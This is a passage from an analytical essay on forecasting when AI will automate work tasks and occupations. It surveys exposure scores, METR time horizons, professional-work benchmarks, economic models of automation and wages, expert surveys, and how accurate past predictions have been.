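To measure Suitability for Machine Learning, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had online workers rate about 2,000 work activities against a list of questions, such as whether anyone can measure success quickly. Michael Webb built the AI Exposure Score by counting how often a verb and noun from a task description, such as "diagnose" and "condition", appeared together in the titles of AI patents.

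The measures differ on which jobs are most exposed. Webb's scores put chemical engineers, optometrists and clinical laboratory technicians near the top, while the ratings for machine learning put concierges, mechanical drafters and funeral directors there. Those ratings ranged only from about 2.8 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges on a scale of 1 to 5, so small differences of opinion could move a job far up or down the ranking.

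There is little evidence that these measures work as forecasts. Webb applied his method to older technologies and found that occupations exposed to patents for robots and software had lost jobs and pay since 1980, but he already knew the outcome. In 2022 Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors tested all three measures on American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Employers whose workers were more exposed later advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, though the strength of the link depended on the measure. They detected no effect on employment or wages across exposed occupations as a whole.

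Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scores of occupations' exposure to language models have been more accurate. Microsoft researchers classified 200,000 conversations with Copilot and found a correlation of 0.73 between those scores and people's use of the assistant for each occupation's work. However, the raters already knew what GPT-4 could do, so their scoring was closer to describing the present than to forecasting. Young workers' employment has also fallen behind in exposed occupations, but nobody has established that AI is the cause.

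### Time horizons

Other researchers test machines directly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

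p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not guarantee that an agent can do a 27-hour task. If b is 0.9, for example, the same agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks under six hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes.

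The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Progress has been regular in that it has not stalled, but its pace has roughly doubled.

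Informed people can forecast this total to within about a factor of two. The same essay records a forecast that the longest horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster decided that the estimate had been too low. But the November figure is close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

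Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and by May METR was warning that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times are also uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

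Equal multiples of a time horizon may not reflect equal improvements, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale.

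One way round this is to compare several scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four and checked which best predicted later results. On three, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth scale, which uses unusual programming problems that allow only five attempts.

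AI may now be helping to speed up its own progress. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of the speed-up at Anthropic, but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't examine the question closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

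### Professional work

Software tasks that can be scored automatically are a small part of the economy. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare an AI's version with a human one without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 48 per cent of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 71 per cent that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83 per cent in March 2026.

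The Remote Labor Index gave almost the opposite impression. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The projects had taken them 29 hours on average. A system gets credit only if reviewers think a reasonable client would accept its work. In October 2025 the best system earned credit on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75 per cent.

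Developers have since released several generations of better models, so these scores are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging AI in late 2026. The GDPval tasks are shorter than the freelance projects, and their instructions contain nearly everything the worker needs to know. The freelance projects also include more design work, in which a system has to check its output for faults such as a missing wall or a video that has lost its sound. Both sets consist of work that people do for money on a computer, yet in late 2025 the best systems succeeded about 20 times as often on the GDPval tasks as on the freelance projects. Exposure scores for "computer work" would not have shown this difference.

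Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents had a 46 per cent success rate on research tasks that take OpenAI's staff two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the best models of September had a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own work.

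Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from his method. Some of the tasks staff give agents may also be impossible for anyone. But METR reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

If the 12-minute and 46 per cent figures apply to roughly the same agents, success on real work also falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that fails a fifth of 12-minute tasks would still complete nearly half of three-hour tasks. A job's length would then be a poor guide to whether the agent will finish it, and a manager would need to know what kind of job it is.

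### Easy questions that machines get wrong

The unevenness extends to questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They then asked 18 models every question six times.

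The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure the five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. It scored 92.4 per cent, which means its mistakes cluster on particular questions.

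Those questions are hard to identify in advance. Kelly and colleagues designed the four versions in each family to test the same skill at the same difficulty. Yet when one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually had trouble with only one version and solved the other three every time. Different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions produced 11 failures in total. Something about that version makes it harder for machines. A forecaster who cannot tell which of four near-identical questions a machine will fail is unlikely to rank thousands of occupational tasks precisely.

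Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. People, by contrast, were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and language. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. How hard people find a question is therefore a misleading guide to how hard it will be for machines, at least among questions that researchers chose because models had got them wrong.

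Extra reasoning does little to help models answer visual questions, though it sped up progress elsewhere. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions but by only three on visual ones.

Models can still improve at vision, however. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 30.5 per cent on visual questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4 per cent. Vision also involves several abilities, and models are better at some than others. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, asks which objects lie near one another in a scene after something has moved. It reports 85.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 71.3 per cent for people on its harder distance questions, though people and models answered different subsets. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), by contrast, eight models all failed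 on 62 per cent of the counting problems in three attempts. Frey and Osborne's category of "perception and manipulation" is too broad to predict results like these.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. When its researchers compared fields in 2025, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they were growing about as fast. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved much more slowly. Its horizon doubled around every 20 months, so by that measure machines are falling further behind in physical work.

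### Rising tides and crashing waves

Machines could improve a little at everything each year, or master a few tasks suddenly while the rest stay out of reach. Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues called these patterns "rising tides" and "crashing waves" in 2026, and tested for them using more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. In over 17,000 evaluations, people who do these tasks for a living judged whether a model's work was good enough to use.

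Researchers found that models' success rates rose across short and long tasks together. On tasks that take people three or four hours, models produced acceptable work about 50 per cent of the time in mid-2024 and about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

METR's results look more like a wave, and the steepness b of its curve explains why. If b is large, tasks just beyond the horizon go from near-certain failure to near-certain success as the horizon passes them, while much longer tasks hardly change. If b is small, success rates rise a little at every length. Programming probably has the steeper curve because it resembles an O-ring job. One bug can make a whole program fail, and a longer program has more places for a bug. Both studies can be right about the tasks they cover.

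A smooth average can also hide jumps in single tasks. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent average came mainly from succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others. For a worker whose job consists mostly of one task, the change may be abrupt even when the average rises gradually.

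### What might predict the order

In 2017, before language models could do much, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell forecast the order in which machines would take over tasks. They expected machine learning to succeed at tasks that have plenty of digital examples and clear, quick feedback on success, and that do not require long chains of reasoning or physical dexterity.

Most of that list has held up well. Machines have advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where examples are plentiful and feedback is immediate, and they still struggle to pick mixed goods from a bin. But the condition about reasoning was badly wrong. It implied that advanced mathematics would be among the last tasks machines took over, yet AI now proves theorems that mathematicians could not. The list still did better than Ng's one-second rule, which cannot rank longer tasks.

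A model that learns from examples needs a record of people doing the task. Training a model by rewarding good answers is practical only if something can easily tell good answers from bad ones. The table sorts some familiar tasks by these two conditions.

| | Results cheap to check | Results costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of examples** | Programming, mathematics: fastest progress | Legal drafting: good drafts that lawyers still check |
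| **Few examples** | Picking mixed goods: slow progress | Caring for frail people, choosing a research direction: slowest progress |

A task can move out of the bottom row if a machine can practise it alone, as AlphaZero did with chess. A robot can also practise in simulation, but only as well as the simulation reproduces physical details such as how slippery a tube of toothpaste is.

METR's latest evaluation supports the distinction between the two columns. It included work whose quality only people could judge, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the machine-made designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But machines are improving at hard-to-check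 tasks too, from a lower base, and their best designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Machines do not always improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check. A computer can score the programming problems on Epoch AI's fourth scale, yet progress on them did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training their models for such problems, although it also had little early data with which to detect a change. If that explanation is right, the order in which machines master tasks depends partly on what companies choose to spend money on, so forecasters have to predict companies' priorities as well as the technology.

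### A boundary or a queue

If data and checking determine the order in which machines take over tasks, the tasks at the end of that order may be automated later or not at all. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) works out the conditions for each outcome. In its model, doing a task produces data that make machines more productive at it, and employers use either machines or people, whichever is cheaper. People's work therefore produces data that help machines replace them.

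Suppose first that data from one task are useless for any other. Machines eventually take over every task if

σ ≤ 1/η

where σ has the same meaning as in Jones and Tonetti's formula, how easily one task can stand in for another, and η measures how strongly extra data keep raising a machine's productivity. When σ is low, the economy needs some of everything. It has to keep producing the tasks for which data are scarce, so data about them build up and machines catch up. When σ is above 1/η, the economy can concentrate on the tasks machines already do well. Those tasks generate still more data, the others fall ever further behind, and people may keep them permanently. Wages then grow without limit, whereas under full automation they stagnate.

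This permanent division would exist because nobody had produced enough data to make machines competitive at the remaining tasks, not because machines are inherently unable to do them. It disappears if data from one task help with related tasks and a chain of such links connects every task to every other. Machines then take over everything in the long run, whatever the values of σ and η. Language models give some reason to expect such links, since training on general text improved them at thousands of tasks at once, but the link from text to tasks that rely on touch seems much weaker.

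Even when the model ends in full automation, the last tasks are automated slowly, because the share left to people falls as a power of time. Suppose, for example, that the share halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. If people do half of all tasks after ten years, they do a quarter after 20, an eighth after 40 and a sixteenth after 80. Under the more familiar exponential decay, halving every ten years, they would do 0.4 per cent after 80 years. This slowdown depends on a fixed stock of machines, and Farboodi and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when people can invest in more of them.

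The model is a theoretical argument about data and has not yet been tested against the order in which tasks have actually been automated. It also leaves out that companies already buy data they lack, whether from specialists who write examples or from people who guide robot arms by remote control. Checking can also become faster, as it has in mathematics, where software can automatically verify proofs that referees would check slowly. Because money and effort can speed up a task's automation, scarce data and slow checking seem much more likely to affect when a task is automated than whether it is.

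The need to check machines' work could still set a lasting limit on them where no later event reveals which decision was right. Examples are a judge's sentence and a choice between two lines of research when nobody ever tries the second. A machine can learn from human decisions in such cases and may come to decide much as experienced people do. But there would be no agreed result that developers could use to train it to do better, or that anyone else could use to show that it had.

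## Whether and when machines will outperform people at every task

Machines may never demonstrably outperform people at everything if no later event can show whether a judge or a machine chose the fairer sentence. How much that matters depends on how one defines the end of task encroachment. Susskind defines it as the point where machines can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people, and calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other forecasters use the same term, or similar ones, for goals that may be much easier or harder to reach.

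### What counts as everything

Susskind's definition concerns how productive machines are, not what they cost. A laundry-folding robot that is more productive than a cleaner meets the definition for that task even if it costs more. Machines could therefore outperform people at every task while most people still had jobs.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, adds cost to the definition. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The laundry robot fails this test until its price falls. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, and to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. The question does not specify a wage, but people who lose work to machines may accept less pay,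 so a machine that is cheaper than a cleaner earning £12 an hour may not be cheaper than one who will work for £6.

AI Impacts asks other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The heads of AI companies usually mean something narrower, AI that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who used a similar definition when he forecast that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. This definition leaves out manual work and, because of the word "almost", the hardest tasks of any kind. More than 10 million Americans work as stockers, janitors, waiters or care aides. Machines could meet this definition without being able to do most of what these people do.

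### Two questions and two answers

AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every task many decades before they can do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2018) reported this gap in the first AI Impacts survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported it again in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of each.

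| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet the researchers put it later. Each person answered only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the wording must account for most of the gap between the dates.

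The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, people who estimated a date for full automation had first named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. The later date might be more accurate, since full automation requires machines to do even the hardest task. But people who think of a single difficult job might also underestimate how soon a general advance could let machines do it.

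People also tend to give later forecasts when they estimate probabilities than when they estimate years. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The researchers also disagree more than the averages show. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both questions from 2023 and finds that the median researcher thought full automation was 20 per cent likely by 2048 and 80 per cent likely by 2103. At least a quarter of the researchers thought it was no more than 1 per cent likely by 2048. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74 years.

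An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked when machines would reach an easier goal, doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were an even chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Ten years later, a different group of researchers gave about the same date for a much harder goal, which suggests that researchers had come to expect faster progress even though the dates were similar.

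Most of that movement came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for every task moved by 13 years in that time, and the date for all occupations moved by 48. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task had moved by one year. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarizes a 2024 survey, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

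Nobody can check the forecasts about every task yet, but the 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach some smaller milestones. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which ChatGPT could do by the end of 2022. They expected it to drive a truck by 2027, and driverless trucks now run on selected routes. Their forecast was too late for writing but looks roughly right for driving, so moving all their dates earlier by the same amount would not correct their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

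### Why more every year need not become everything

The surveys cover when machines might outperform people at every task, but not how. Susskind's account of steady encroachment does not explain how either, because the share of tasks that machines perform could rise every year and still never reach 100 per cent.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied an intermediate case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. If that fraction is θ, the share of tasks left to people after t years is

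(1 − θ)^t

If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, they do 64 per cent of all tasks after 20 years, 92 per cent after 50 and 99 per cent after about 90. No task is permanently safe, and the machines' share approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it. The number of tasks they take over shrinks each year, from 5 per cent of all tasks in the first year to less than 2 per cent in the twenty-first, even though the rate stays the same. Someone counting tasks could easily mistake this decline for a limit on what machines can do.

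If the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year falls quickly enough, there is a limit to the share they will ever do. Suppose they take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks in the first year, 2.5 per cent in the second, 1.25 per cent in the third, and so on. They will never do more than about 10 per cent of the tasks that people had at the start. In general, machines approach 100 per cent only if the sum of the yearly fractions grows without limit. Even then, progress can be very slow. If the fraction is 5 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third, and so on, machines eventually do almost everything, but after a thousand years people would still do 69 per cent of the original tasks.

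These cases are hard to distinguish using past data. The last two sequences are identical over the first two years, so a forecaster would need to know how difficult the remaining tasks are to say which one would continue.

New tasks raise a further problem, because they increase the total. Suppose machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, while companies add new human tasks equal to 2 per cent of all existing tasks. The human share then settles at

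0.02 / (0.05 + 0.02)

or about 29 per cent. Machines keep taking over tasks forever, but their share stops at 71 per cent. If machines can do three-quarters of the new tasks from the start, the human share settles at about 7 per cent instead. The outcome depends heavily on who gets the new tasks, which nobody has measured.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, have a good reply to the argument that new tasks will keep people in work. They divide work into units much smaller than the tasks in a job description, such as recalling a fact, reading a facial expression or deciding whether to try again. They argue that innovation mostly recombines units people could already do. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. If they are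 right, the number of units is fixed, and new jobs do not delay the point at which machines can do all of them.

The reply works only if machines that can do the small units can also combine them. Agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, so combining units seems to be a separate difficulty. But combining is presumably made of small units too, such as keeping track of a plan, so machines may learn it too.

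Measurements of success rates have the same problem as counts of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) expanded their study of text-based work to more than 6,000 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed 88 to 97 per cent of the time on most such tasks by 2030. That would greatly change office work, but giving an acceptable answer 97 per cent of the time is not the same as outperforming people, and the study leaves out all work that isn't text.

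### Ranking tasks by the computing they need

Korinek and Suh try to measure how difficult the remaining tasks are by ranking them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. The ranking often differs from how hard people find the tasks. An arithmetic operation takes a computer one step, while a human brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless but requires a lot of computation. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

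Whether machines will ever be able to do every task then depends on how complex human tasks get. If there are human tasks above any given level of complexity, some tasks will always be left. This is what happens in Aghion, Jones and Jones's case, which arises, for example, if every tenfold increase in computing lets machines do half of the remaining tasks and computing grows tenfold at regular intervals. If there is a most complex human task, machines reach it on a definite date and can do every task from then on.

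Korinek and Suh argue that there is a most complex task people can do, because the human brain has finite computing power. They cite Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. The argument supports Susskind's view that no task is beyond machines in principle, at least for mental work, but it is much less useful for predicting when machines will do every task. A single leading AI chip reached about that speed in 2022, and machines still cannot do everything a brain can. The main obstacle since then must have been finding or training the right program, and knowing that the brain's speed is finite is not enough to estimate how much computing that takes.

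Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. In the model, machines and people are equally good at any task machines can do, every task is essential, and investors can build more capital. As long as people have enough tasks to themselves, labour is scarce and well paid. When too few are left, some people have to compete with machines on the other tasks, and a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. This happens once

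β ≥ K / (K + L)

where β is the share of tasks machines can do, K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers, with a unit of capital defined as the amount that does as much as one worker.

The table gives the wage for one worker with 4 or 9 units of capital. It uses Jones and Tonetti's output formula for weak links, with σ set to 0.5. A wage of 1 equals what a unit of capital earns when machines can do everything.

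| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 3.24 |
| 70% | 1.99 | 4.31 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation first raises the wage and then lowers it. With 4 units of capital, the wage has finished falling by the time machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, even though the rest still require a person. Adding capital postpones the fall, because the tasks left to people become the scarce part of production again. Once machines can do every task, adding capital cannot prevent the fall. Unlike in Susskind's model, the wage does not fall to zero, because here a machine never becomes more productive than a worker at a given task.

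Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of rich countries over the past century.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Output grows much faster than in the first case, but wages collapse as machines approach the last task.
- **Full automation in five years.** Growth is around ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse sooner.
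- **A burst of automation, then a long tail.** Machines take over many tasks quickly, perhaps most mental work, while others stay difficult. Wages collapse, then recover once investors have built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

The 5- and 20-year dates come from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The simulations show what would follow if he were right, but provide no evidence that he is.

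The model also shows that workers can lose out before machines can do every task, even if machines never get that far. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 5 per cent a year, capital per worker eventually has to grow by more than 5 per cent a year to keep labour scarce. If there are too few very complex tasks, investment cannot keep up, and wages collapse while humans still have some tasks left. Forecasters therefore should not assume that wages will hold up until full automation.

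When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers may earn ever higher wages at the tasks machines cannot yet do, while most people's pay falls sharply. Average wages could then rise for years even as the typical worker became poorer.

The weakest part of the model is its single ranking of tasks. If complexity were the only obstacle, machines would have learned to empty bins long before they proved new theorems, unless emptying bins requires more computing. It may, but scarce data, robots' poor dexterity and the cost of checking results could also explain the order in which machines have learned tasks. The ranking combines all of these into one number that nobody can measure in advance.

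### Tying automation to investment in computing

In Korinek and Suh's model, the speed of automation is an assumption. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online, it depends on investment. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and do each more cheaply. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

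Epoch AI distinguishes the computing used to train an AI system from the computing used to run it. The first mostly determines which tasks AI can do, and the second determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. An economy could therefore have a system capable of every task but too few chips to replace most people. Users of its model can also choose whether displaced workers all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or never work again. Real labour markets would fall somewhere between these extremes.

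The feedback from output to investment is a good reason not to assume that automation will continue at its past pace. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated in 2024 that investors had already put ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project into AI. If automation pays for more automation, the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year could rise. It could also fall because of limits on energy, on how fast companies can build factories and on how efficient hardware can become, all of which Epoch AI takes into account.

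GATE's date for full automation depends largely on the amount of effective compute that its users think full automation requires, and nobody knows that amount. Korinek and Suh note that computing for leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, entering a figure 10,000 times as high, with all other assumptions unchanged, would delay full automation by less than seven years. If computing doubled only every two years, as under Moore's law, the delay would be about 27 years.

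Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's list of tasks never changes and that data play no separate role. Those omissions favour an earlier date for full automation, since new tasks could give people more work and a lack of data could slow automation. The model also leaves out progress unrelated to AI, which makes its growth slower than it might be. The simulation is most useful for finding out which assumptions would have to change to move a forecast from 2035 to 2070.

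### What company leaders predicted

People who run AI companies have given much earlier dates than most researchers. In 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AI might be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which would be March 2030 if he meant 2,000 days and December 2032 if he meant 3,000. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that what he calls powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026".

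Only Amodei's earliest date has come, and he offered it as a possibility. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. AI now solves mathematical problems that had defeated leading mathematicians, which meets part of the description. But on METR's tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed only half the time at work that takes a person 27 hours. The description also doesn't include tasks such as cleaning a hotel room, so machines that met it in full would still fall short of outperforming people at every task.

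A bolder forecast has already failed. In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person within two years. Shortly before that deadline, the best system tested on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on fewer than one in 25 freelance projects. Musk could reply that being smart is different from finishing a video to a client's satisfaction, since his forecast didn't specify any task that AI would be able to do.

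Such errors have a long history. In 1965, the year of his argument about wages, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would within 20 years be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and he was wrong by at least four decades. His mistake is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about the last tasks, even from people who understand the technology. But it is not enough reason to dismiss today's forecasts, because machines in 1965 could do almost none of the mental work they do now.

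*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and reports that most of them fall far short of what company leaders have warned about.

### Scoring the forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

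| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
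| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median forecast in the 2024 survey of AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

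Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the older, slower trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. A system that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a test may have improved as much as one that goes from 10 to 20, so small early gains can be a sign of large ones to come.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The median was too low for a test of simple computer use (60 per cent, against a result of 72.6) and for a test of hacking (by 20 points). These respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, writing in August of that year, expected by the end of 2026.

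Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. The rule is useful for judging claims about the next model, but there is little reason to think it holds for the decade that Hassabis mentioned in 2023, where it would put the arrival of human-level AI between 2033 and 2053. A delay over months of work on a known method may not resemble a delay over decades that depends on methods nobody has invented.

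*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research extremely quickly, has also been fairly accurate so far. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most of the scenario's dramatic events are set in the future, so its accuracy so far does not confirm them.

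Todd's comparison has two limits as evidence about whether machines will outperform people at every task. Most of the forecasts with large errors concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and machines have improved fastest. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and national output by now. The comparison supports expecting faster progress on tasks like those in the tests, but it provides almost no evidence either way about tasks such as caring for old people or fitting car seats.

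### What encroachment gives a forecaster

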